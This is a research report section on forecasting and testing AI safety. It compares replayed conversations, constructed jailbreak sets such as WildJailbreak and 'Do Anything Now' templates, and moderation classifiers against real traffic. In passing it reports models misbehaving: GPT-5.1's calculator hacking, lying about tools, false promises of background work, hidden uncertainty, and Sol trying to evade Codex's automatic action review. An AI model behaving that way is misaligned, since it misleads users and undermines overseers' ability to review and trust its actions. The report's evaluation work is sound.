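### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for instance in its software or the behaviour of its tools. It can also be wrong because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. The comparison mentioned earlier, of GPT-5.4's replies on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own, separates these causes by splitting the forecast error into two factors:

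forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual)

Both rates in the first factor come from the simulator, so only the conversations differ. In the second factor, the conversations come from the same model's traffic, so only the environment differs. The factors can offset each other. If an unrealistic environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

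The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been the 2.5-fold difference between the two sets of conversations. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will type. The conversations still matter, though. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so not all of the weekly variation came from users. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have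 been better.

Recent conversations can't include requests that people will make only because the new model can handle them, such as requests in a cipher that the old model couldn't read. Williams and colleagues say more generally that old conversations may not reveal risks that come with new abilities, and that sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily would not help.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

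The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their auditor on a simulation of that release, and it found the behaviour. They call this limited evidence. Calculator hacking was also the model's most common misaligned behaviour, which made it easier to find.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The threshold follows from the sample size, because a behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed the auditor would catch anything that occurred at least ten times. That assumption fails if the auditor systematically overlooks some kind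 of deception, and a larger sample would not help.

### Agents that use tools

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses when they replayed their sample of Codex sessions. A transcript alone is not enough to replay a coding agent's work, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

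The researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The original session lets the simulator repeat failures such as a dropped connection, which matters because unexpected errors often lead agents to misbehave. To check realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

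This is strong evidence of realism as judged by GPT-5.4, but the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against that same judge. In a more relevant check, GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions, and its simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the known real ones. OpenAI then used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 and estimated that the new model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always in minor ways.

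### WildChat in place of private logs

Researchers without access to ChatGPT's traffic can replay WildChat conversations instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and compared the resulting failure rates with those in production. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when replaying recent production conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

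That is better than one might expect from conversations two to three years older than the traffic they are meant to represent. Still, an auditor who relied on them to choose the safer of two models would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time. They also ranked the five models in each category and found an average correlation of 0.57 between the WildChat and production rankings, so replaying WildChat conversations reveals some differences between models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at close to its production rate, although no one in WildChat was using a model with a browser.

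For the six categories they consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. A multiplicative error can't be less than 1, so the average for those six must be at least 37, yet they give an average of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole in the same post. The two averages were presumably calculated differently, and a few extreme misses may account for much of the 37. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, because WildChat's mostly short chats contain little that resembles agentic work.

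Outside auditors would also lack OpenAI's access to the models' reasoning, which the grader uses to judge dishonesty. Williams and colleagues found that without the reasoning, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error rose slightly overall, from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may be the only sign that the model had doubts.

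Both studies make the auditor's task look somewhat easier than it is. They used OpenAI's own graders and, in Sheahan and Carroll's case, the same safeguards that ChatGPT has. An auditor who sends WildChat prompts through the API may be testing a model with a different system prompt and safeguards from ChatGPT's. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. Other developers could check this by comparing WildChat results with their own traffic, as Williams and colleagues urge.

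### Forecasts and scrutiny since June 2026

OpenAI continued to publish forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and about the same overall level of disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It predicts that unsafe replies about mental health will fall by roughly 40% and that sexual content will rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this rise did not materially change the model's risk.

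The predicted changes come from comparing simulations of both models, which should cancel some of the bias. The card singles out these two changes because they passed a significance test at the 10% level, with no correction for testing many categories. Testing ten independent categories this way would flag at least one up to 65% of the time even if none had really changed.

The median error of 1.2 in the same card comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it measures only error from the environment, not from changes in what users ask. It is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 1.5, but it does suggest that the environment has become more realistic.

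OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Those forecasts included about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The July card predicts no significant change in harassment between GPT-5.5 and Sol, so most of the gap between 56 and 8.6 probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old grader and software running alongside the new ones.

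OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary, adds that Astra never tried to get round Codex's automatic review of its actions, while Sol did so in 5% of cases. These results compare two models on OpenAI employees' work and do not forecast how often either would misbehave in public use. OpenAI also says that Astra is less *monitorable* than Sol, meaning that its reasoning reveals less about its behaviour to a monitor. The forecasts for dishonesty depend on that reasoning, so some of Astra's misbehaviour may go uncounted.

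No outside group seems to have replicated the forecasts, and none could repeat the main study without OpenAI's logs. Press coverage has mostly repeated the favourable figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% but not the failure to beat a forecast of no change. In a forum post about their work, Williams and colleagues present the 92% as a result for GPT-5.4, but it pools 13 comparisons from three releases, and only four involve GPT-5.4. The other nine are retrospective, so OpenAI could already have looked up the outcomes.

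## Where the two kinds of test rank safety training differently

A developer comparing several ways to make a model safer will usually run the same tests on each version and keep the one that does best. If the versions rank the same on constructed prompts as on users' own prompts, the choice of test hardly matters. Few studies have tested the same set of training methods on both kinds of prompt, but image recognition researchers studied a similar question earlier and on a larger scale.

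### The precedent in image recognition

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers, all trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, under 213 conditions. In some conditions, the researchers altered the test photographs by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, or by making *adversarial* changes, which are tiny pixel adjustments calculated to mislead a classifier. Other conditions used unaltered photographs from a new source. One used ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set.

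A classifier that is good in general tends to do well on all of these tests, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore took 78 ordinary classifiers and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on a shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. They then measured how far each of the other classifiers lay above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy the curve predicts

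Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, where the curve predicts 70%, so its effective robustness is 5 points. A second classifier scores 90% on the standard test and 76% on the shifted one, where the curve predicts 82%. The second gets more of the shifted photographs right, but its effective robustness is −6 points.

Among classifiers with some special training, effective robustness to altered photographs poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial changes. These figures average over many alterations. Some individual ones, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural shifts better, but none did so consistently.

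A method can also improve effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the shifted data. On one set of videos, classifiers with adversarial training were 6.7 points more accurate under small changes between neighbouring frames than the curve predicted. Yet classifiers of one common design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames with the training than without it.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute part of this. They trained a standard classifier on artificially distorted photographs and tested it on new collections of natural images. Training on distorted images reduced its error rate from 63.9% to 53.2% on paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Every method that had helped with artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But distorted training images made almost no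 difference when classifiers trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones. The error rate was about 57% without the distortions and between 55% and 59% with them.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that much of the difference comes from texture, which image classifiers rely on heavily. Artificial distortions disrupt texture, and so do paint and blur, so training on the distortions prepares a classifier for paint and blur. French shops differ in their architecture, which none of the distortions imitate. On this account, a constructed test predicts performance on a natural shift when both change the same feature of the input. For a chatbot, constructed jailbreaks would then be a good guide to performance on users' jailbreaks if both have the features that safety training taught the model to react to.

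In safety testing, the counterpart of Taori and colleagues' correction for general accuracy is to compare false refusals as well as attack success rates.

### Six ways of training one model

*WildTeaming at Scale* contains a comparison of this kind, although it was meant to find out which parts of the WildJailbreak data set are useful. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on about 300,000 ordinary instructions together with examples from WildJailbreak. The prompts in those examples are either plain or in the style of a jailbreak, and either harmful or harmless, which makes four kinds. The full mixture had 50,000 examples of each kind, and five other mixtures left out one or more kinds.

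The researchers tested each resulting model on direct requests from HarmBench, on WildJailbreak's own test set of 2,000 composed jailbreaks, and on 300 prompts that put HarmBench requests into the "Do Anything Now" templates that Shen and colleagues had collected from forums. They also counted how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates:

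| WildJailbreak prompts used in training | Direct requests | User-written templates | WildJailbreak test set | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, plain and jailbreak-style | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
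| Jailbreak-style only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Without any of these examples, the rates were 59.1%, 66.0% and 71.0%, so every mixture was better than none on all three tests, but the best mixture depended on the test. A developer who looked only at the WildJailbreak test set would prefer training on harmful jailbreaks alone, at 1.0%, to the full mixture, at 1.7%. On templates that users wrote, the model trained on harmful jailbreaks alone gave harmful answers more than three times as often as the model trained on the full mixture.

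*Spearman's rank correlation* summarises how well two orders agree. Rank the n methods on each test, from the lowest attack success rate to the highest, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. Then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. For the WildJailbreak test set and the templates, the calculation goes like this:

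| Prompts used in training | Rank on WildJailbreak | Rank on templates | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Plain only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain harmful only | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Jailbreak-style only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.14 for the direct requests and the templates, and −0.49 for the direct requests and the WildJailbreak test set. The worst disagreement is therefore between two constructed sets.

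Six methods are too few to draw firm conclusions from these numbers. Two random rankings of six methods would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Two of the mixtures are also almost tied on the templates, at 43.7% and 44.3%, a difference of two prompts. If they swapped ranks, the correlation would rise from 0.37 to 0.54.

Most of the disagreement behind the 0.37 comes from the two mixtures that contained harmful jailbreaks but no harmless prompts. The models trained on them refused more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, but only 10.0% and 7.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of plain harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. They seem to have learned to refuse prompts in WildJailbreak's style, whatever the request. This was of limited use against the "Do Anything Now" templates, which have a different style. The other four mixtures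 rank in the same order on both tests.

A second experiment in the same work supports this reading. The researchers trained 24 more models with half as many ordinary instructions and between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples, and this time every mixture included harmless prompts. The published rates give a correlation of 0.97 between the templates and the WildJailbreak test set. Part of that correlation comes from the amount of data, because the 24 models are three recipes with eight amounts of safety data each, and more data helped on both tests. But the two tests also separate the recipes in the same way, with the plain-only models clearly worst on both. The correlation between the templates and HarmBench's direct requests is about −0.2.

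The constructed jailbreak set ranked these mixtures much as the user-written templates did, provided that no model was refusing prompts for their style alone. How far this result extends is uncertain, because the base model is old and the researchers composed the WildJailbreak test set by much the same method as the training data. The templates are also only partly natural, since users wrote the preambles but the requests came from HarmBench. The study reports only one trained model per mixture, so it can't show how much the rates would vary across repeated training runs.

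### Training methods tested on WildChat

A closer approach to natural prompts comes from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, who used 370 malicious requests from WildChat. They compared three ways of making small models safer. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests outright. Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, teaches it to reason about a safety policy before it answers anything. EASE, their own method, teaches it to reason in this way only when a prompt looks like a jailbreak, which saves computing time. The table gives attack success rates for three models, each in its original form and after each kind of training:

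| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B: WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5 1.5B: WildChat | Qwen2.5 3B: WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5 3B: WildChat | Llama 3.2 3B: WildJailbreak | Llama 3.2 3B: WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42.8% | 32.2% | 46.7% | 29.2% | 32.5% | 40.3% |
| Refusal training | 23.3% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.7% | 12.2% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
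| EASE | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 3.4% | 8.4% |

On all three models, the constructed prompts and the users' prompts rank the four versions in the same order. Part of that agreement is luck, because the gap between EASE and deliberative alignment on the 370 WildChat prompts is one prompt on the smaller Qwen model and three on the larger one. The gap is substantial only on Llama, at about 50 prompts. Both tests clearly rank the untreated model last, and they rank the two methods that use reasoning above refusal training.

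The two kinds of test differ more in how much improvement they show than in how they rank the methods. EASE cut the attack success rate by 84% to 90% on WildJailbreak but by 58% to 79% on WildChat. A developer who relied on the WildJailbreak figures would expect far fewer failures on users' requests than occurred. On the larger Qwen model, switching from deliberative alignment to EASE halved the attack success rate on constructed jailbreaks but barely changed it on WildChat.

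Shi and colleagues also tested the models on the 1,405 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' forum collection. One pair of methods reversed their ranking on this set, with deliberative alignment failing on 2.2% of the prompts and EASE on 3.5% on the smaller Qwen model, a difference of about 18 prompts. Even the untreated models failed on only 8% to 13% of the set, perhaps because many of the templates contain no harmful request until a user adds one.

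One automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, scored all of these replies. Shi and colleagues had also used it to filter the training examples and to find the jailbreaks each model needed more training on, so its systematic errors could have affected both the training and the tests.

In the same table, Llama was the safest of the three models on WildJailbreak before any extra training and the larger Qwen model was the least safe, but on WildChat the order of all three was reversed. Shi and colleagues don't discuss this reversal because they were comparing methods, not models. The 11-point gap between Llama and the larger Qwen model on WildChat is about 41 prompts, which is too many to attribute to chance.

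### WildChat and a synthetic auditor

The best evidence that natural and constructed tests agree comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who compared a ranking based on WildChat with one based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates entire conversations to test a model. Petri's invented situations last several turns and are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, helping with misuse, or undermining human oversight. They have little in common with WildChat's mostly short chats.

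For the WildChat ranking, 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll gave it no list of forbidden behaviour, because companies forbid different things. They took the Petri scores from a chart that Jan Leike of Anthropic published in January 2026, and worked out the names of the unlabelled models from their release dates.

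Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Spearman's correlation was 0.973, which for eleven models corresponds to a Σ d² of 6. Together with the two disagreeing pairs, this means that the rankings differed only in the position of one model, which was two places higher in one ranking than in the other.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without claiming to know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that also affects how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary chats could replace elaborate constructed scenarios, at least for ranking models. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend less on its dramatic scenarios than its purpose suggests. Models also make ordinary mistakes in Petri's conversations, such as complying too readily, refusing at the wrong moment, inventing facts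 or hiding uncertainty. If these mistakes are frequent enough to determine the overall score, both rankings measure the same common failures, and neither is much evidence about rare and serious ones.

The second explanation assumes less. Ten thousand mostly brief chats can hardly contain many attempts to undermine human oversight, so the WildChat score must mostly reflect common failures. The first explanation also has to assume that models with few common failures have few serious ones. Researchers could test this assumption by removing ordinary mistakes from Petri's score. If the WildChat score still predicted which models resist oversight in Petri's scenarios, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

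The choice of models probably also contributed to the high correlation. In both sets of results, scores followed a similar trend over time, within companies and between them. When newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two sensible tests will put them in a similar order. The methods in *WildTeaming at Scale* differed only in their safety examples, so two tests are much less likely to rank them alike. Sheahan and Carroll's category-by-category comparison of five OpenAI models gave the average correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and production described earlier. A correlation of 0.973 across several companies' models therefore doesn't guarantee similar results when a developer is choosing between two versions of one model.

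The judging may also be biased. GPT-5.4 did not know which model had written each reply, but OpenAI trains its models on similar policies, so the judge may have approved of replies that resembled its own. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking of all 15 models with o3 as the judge, and the order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.971 and 5 of 105 pairs reversed. Since o3 is also an OpenAI model, this doesn't rule out a preference shared by both judges. The agreement with Petri is somewhat better evidence against such a bias, because a strong preference for OpenAI's models should have pulled the WildChat ranking away from one that Anthropic researchers produced with a different tool.

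### Why the orders differ

The quickest thing to check about a reversal is whether it could be noise. If two models fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the same n prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

√[(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / n]

On the constructed WildJailbreak test set, training on the harmful jailbreaks alone did 0.7 points better than training on the full mixture, with a standard error of about 0.4. On the templates, the two differed by 30.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. Chance might explain the small difference on WildJailbreak, but not the large one on the templates. Chance is a better explanation for EASE's narrow lead over deliberative alignment on the two Qwen models in WildChat.

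The WildJailbreak result also illustrates a floor effect. Four of the six mixtures scored between 0.2% and 2.5%, so the test could hardly separate them, while their rates on the templates ranged from 14.0% to 44.3%. In Shi and colleagues' study, scores on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plain harmful requests, were even closer to zero. On Llama, deliberative alignment scored 0.00% and EASE scored 0.32%, a difference of one prompt. Such a test can confirm that both methods handle plain requests, but it can't show which is better. A test is equally unable to rank models when they all give harmful answers to almost every prompt.

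Selecting prompts against one model changes where these limits lie. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one classifier had misclassified. Weaker classifiers scored close to chance, so the test could not distinguish between them. Among stronger classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A set of prompts that one model failed on may likewise exaggerate the differences among its successors and hide those among weaker models. OpenAI selected its Challenging Prompts in much the same way.

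Overlap with the training data is another cause, and it can distort tests with user-written prompts as easily as tests with constructed ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* includes a model trained on three public safety data sets, including the "Do Anything Now" collection itself, and another trained on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Each did better than the other on the test that resembled its own training data. The first model gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the template prompts, compared with 36.7% for the second. On the WildJailbreak test set, the rates were 67.7% and 0.2%.

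The researchers also trained models on the public data sets separately and found that the improvement on templates came from the forum collection. Training on that collection alone cut the rate on templates from 66.0% to 27.3%, but only from 71.0% to 68.3% on WildJailbreak. Training on the other two data sets together gave 71.0% on templates, which is no improvement. An evaluator who trusted the template score because real users had written the templates would have wrongly concluded that the public data provided general resistance to jailbreaks. Training on the full WildJailbreak mixture, which did not include the forum collection, gave 14.0% on the templates. This is much stronger evidence that a method carries over.

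Overlap with the training data probably also explains part of EASE's larger gains on WildJailbreak, since Shi and colleagues took some of their training prompts from that data set. They say all three methods used the same harmful prompts, so the overlap may have inflated every method's improvement without changing how the methods rank.

Two tests with the same types of prompt can rank models differently if they weight those types differently, as in the invented example of encoded requests. The results by tactic in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggest how this might happen with real models. On the whole WildJailbreak test set, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was safer than the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, at 36.0% against 43.9% (lower is safer). On the prompts labelled as fiction, GPT-4 did worse, at 52.4% against 33.3%. These percentages imply only about 21 fiction prompts and a difference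 of four replies, so the evidence is far from conclusive. But users rely heavily on fiction, and a test with their mix of tactics could reverse the ranking of these two models. The reversal between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on violent wrongdoing may have a similar cause.

Some reversals remain after all these checks because the tests measure different abilities. Refusing a plain harmful request and recognising one inside a jailbreak are separate skills, and training can improve one much more than the other. Among the 24 additional models in *WildTeaming at Scale*, these three each had 60,000 safety examples:

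| Safety examples | Direct requests | User-written templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 0.6% | 46.3% |
| Jailbreak-style only | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| All kinds | 2.5% | 14.3% |

The plain-only and jailbreak-only models swap ranks, by margins far too large to be noise. Both columns use requests from HarmBench, so the main difference between them is the template. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a milder case among five models with safety training. The model trained with a method called DAPO ranked second on StrongREJECT's plain requests, with an attack success rate of 3.2%, but fourth on WildJailbreak, with 27.1%. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are both constructed, so an evaluator could see this kind of reversal without using a log.

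The reversal between Llama and Qwen on WildChat is probably another example, although its exact cause is unclear. Most of the messages that moderation tools flag in WildChat are sexual, and users often don't need to disguise such requests. Llama may have resisted elaborate jailbreaks better than Qwen but been more likely to write what WildChat's users asked for. Scores for each topic, with and without a jailbreak, would show whether this explanation is right.

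When two tests measure different abilities, more prompts or better judging will not make their rankings match. The developer has to decide how much each ability matters, or find training that does reasonably well at both. In the table above, the model trained on all kinds of examples is best on neither test, but it scores within two points of the best model on direct requests and within four on templates.

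## Moderation classifiers on real traffic and on constructed attacks

As well as training a chatbot to refuse, a developer can run a moderation classifier alongside it and block whatever the classifier flags. The source of the test prompts matters even more for the classifier than for the chatbot. A constructed set of attacks can supply the harmful prompts needed to measure attack success rate. But a deployed classifier must also let through the requests for recipes, essays and spreadsheet formulas that make up nearly all traffic, and a set of attacks doesn't include these.

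### Precision when harm is rare

Let r be the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags, known as its *recall*, and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake, its *false positive rate*. If a share π of all prompts is harmful, then its *precision*, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, is:

precision = (π × r) / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 98.9%. If it instead screens 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are right, so its precision is about 8%.

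To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.09%. Evaluators would need tens of thousands of harmless prompts to measure a rate that low, since 1,000 would produce only about one false alarm.

Many comparisons of classifiers report *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on precision, so it also depends on how common harmful prompts are. Two invented classifiers show how this can reverse a ranking:

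| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 0.05% |
| F1 when half the prompts are harmful | 94.2% | 75.0% |
| F1 when 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful | 15.1% | 57.2% |

Classifier A scores 19 points higher than the other classifier on the balanced test but 42 points lower on real traffic, although neither classifier's behavior changes between the two.

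### The precedent from hate speech

Researchers have tested hate speech detectors on both constructed cases and a representative sample of social media posts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the constructed test, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations whose work relates to online hate, then chose 29 abilities to test. For each ability, they wrote short cases with an unambiguous label, often pairing a hateful sentence with a harmless one that differs by a single word, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". Of the 3,728 cases, 68.8% are hateful.

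Two commercial detectors failed in opposite ways on the test. Perspective flagged every direct threat, but also most harmless sentences that resemble hate. It passed only 3.8% of negated hateful statements, such as one that no member of a group deserves to die, and 15.6% of posts that quote hate to condemn it. SiftNinja passed 96.2% of the negated statements but caught only 4.5% of the direct threats, presumably because it flagged very little text of any kind.

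HateCheck can identify such faults but cannot show how often they matter in use. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues scored detectors by *average precision*. To calculate it, evaluators sort the posts from most to least suspicious and average the precision over all levels of recall. Across the detectors and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on HateDay. For languages other than English, the HateCheck figures come from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of similar tests. These are the results for two languages:

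| Detector | English: HateCheck | English: HateDay | Spanish: HateCheck | Spanish: HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Best open-source hate speech detector | 82.2% | 9.0% | 82.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 88.5% | 4.6% | 84.9% | 7.2% |
| Aya 23 8B, prompted | 87.4% | 3.5% | 85.3% | 7.6% |

Much of the drop could come from the rarity of hate alone. A detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is about 69% on HateCheck and 0.4% for English on HateDay. Perspective's 10.1% is about 25 times the chance level on HateDay. A hypothetical detector that flags 90% of hateful posts and 20% of the rest would have a precision of 91% on HateCheck's mix and about 2% on HateDay's. The lower score means that most of the posts detectors flag on HateDay would be false alarms, but it doesn't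 prove that detectors are worse at recognising hate in real posts.

The rarity of hate may also explain some differences in scores between countries. Perspective scored 42.9% on Indian tweets and 12.3% on American ones, but hate made up 1.7% of the Indian tweets and 0.5% of the American ones. Both scores are therefore about 25 times chance.

The detector that did best on HateCheck also did best on HateDay in all six languages that both tests cover, but the order of the other detectors often changed. The open-source detector did worse than at least one of the two prompted language models on HateCheck in four of the six languages, but beat both on HateDay in all six. Tonneau and colleagues seem to have chosen it from up to five candidates because of its HateDay score, which would favour it on that test.

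Existing research data sets were a worse guide to performance on HateDay than HateCheck was. In four of eight languages, the detector that scored highest on the research data was not the one that scored highest on HateDay. In Indonesian, an open-source detector scored 90.2% on the research data and 3.5% on HateDay, perhaps because its developers had trained it on some of that research data.

HateDay also contained problems unrelated to the share of hateful posts. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country ranked as most likely to be hateful, about a third were offensive but not hateful. Some of the other false positives quoted hate speech, a weakness that HateCheck had exposed. But HateCheck did not prepare anyone for political hate, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. The two tests define hate differently, so a detector that follows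 one definition perfectly will make mistakes under the other. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group, while HateDay gives a tweet calling Greens vermin as an example of hate.

Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better where research had focused on the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 languages and countries. They also calculated that, because precision was low, moderators using the best public detectors would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of hate.

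### Chatbot classifiers on ToxicChat and on constructed sets

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found that the open classifiers then available for chatbot prompts detected plain harmful prompts fairly well but missed many jailbreaks. They trained a classifier, also called WildGuard, to close this gap. In their tests, placing it in front of a chatbot cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

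WildGuard was trained mostly on synthetic prompts. Only 1,888 of its 86,759 examples, about 2%, came from real chat logs, and OpenAI's moderation tool labeled those. Its test set, WildGuardTest, is entirely synthetic. Rao and colleagues made the test's jailbreaks with the WildTeaming method, which they had also used for much of the training data, so WildGuard should have an advantage on this test that it would lack on real traffic.

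A later comparison includes both WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, the sample of prompts from Vicuna's public demo. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, measured the F1 of seven existing classifiers on these and other sets:

| Classifier | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6% | 81.6% | 75.2% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 72.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.5% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
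| WildGuard 7B | 70.8% | 88.9% | 98.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4% | 54.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8% | 76.4% | 99.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3% | 73.0% | 97.2% |

Nine of the 21 pairs of classifiers rank in opposite orders on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Both ShieldGemma models score higher than both Llama Guard models on ToxicChat but lower on WildGuardTest, which accounts for four pairs. NemoGuard and the larger ShieldGemma model also score higher than PolyGuard and WildGuard on ToxicChat but lower on WildGuardTest, which accounts for another four. The ninth pair is PolyGuard and WildGuard, whose scores differ by less than a point on each test.

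The Spearman correlation between the seven classifiers' rankings on ToxicChat and on WildGuardTest is 0.25 (the squared rank differences sum to 42, giving 1 − 252/336). Between ToxicChat and HarmBench it is −0.43, with 14 of the 21 pairs of classifiers in reversed order. Seven classifiers are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, but neither constructed set would have helped much in choosing a classifier for ToxicChat's users.

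HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a classifier cannot raise a false alarm on it. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 100% on HarmBench and about 13% on ToxicChat, where 7.1% of the prompts are toxic. Even ToxicChat probably has a higher share of harmful prompts than most services receive, so a classifier's precision could be much lower in ordinary traffic than on ToxicChat.

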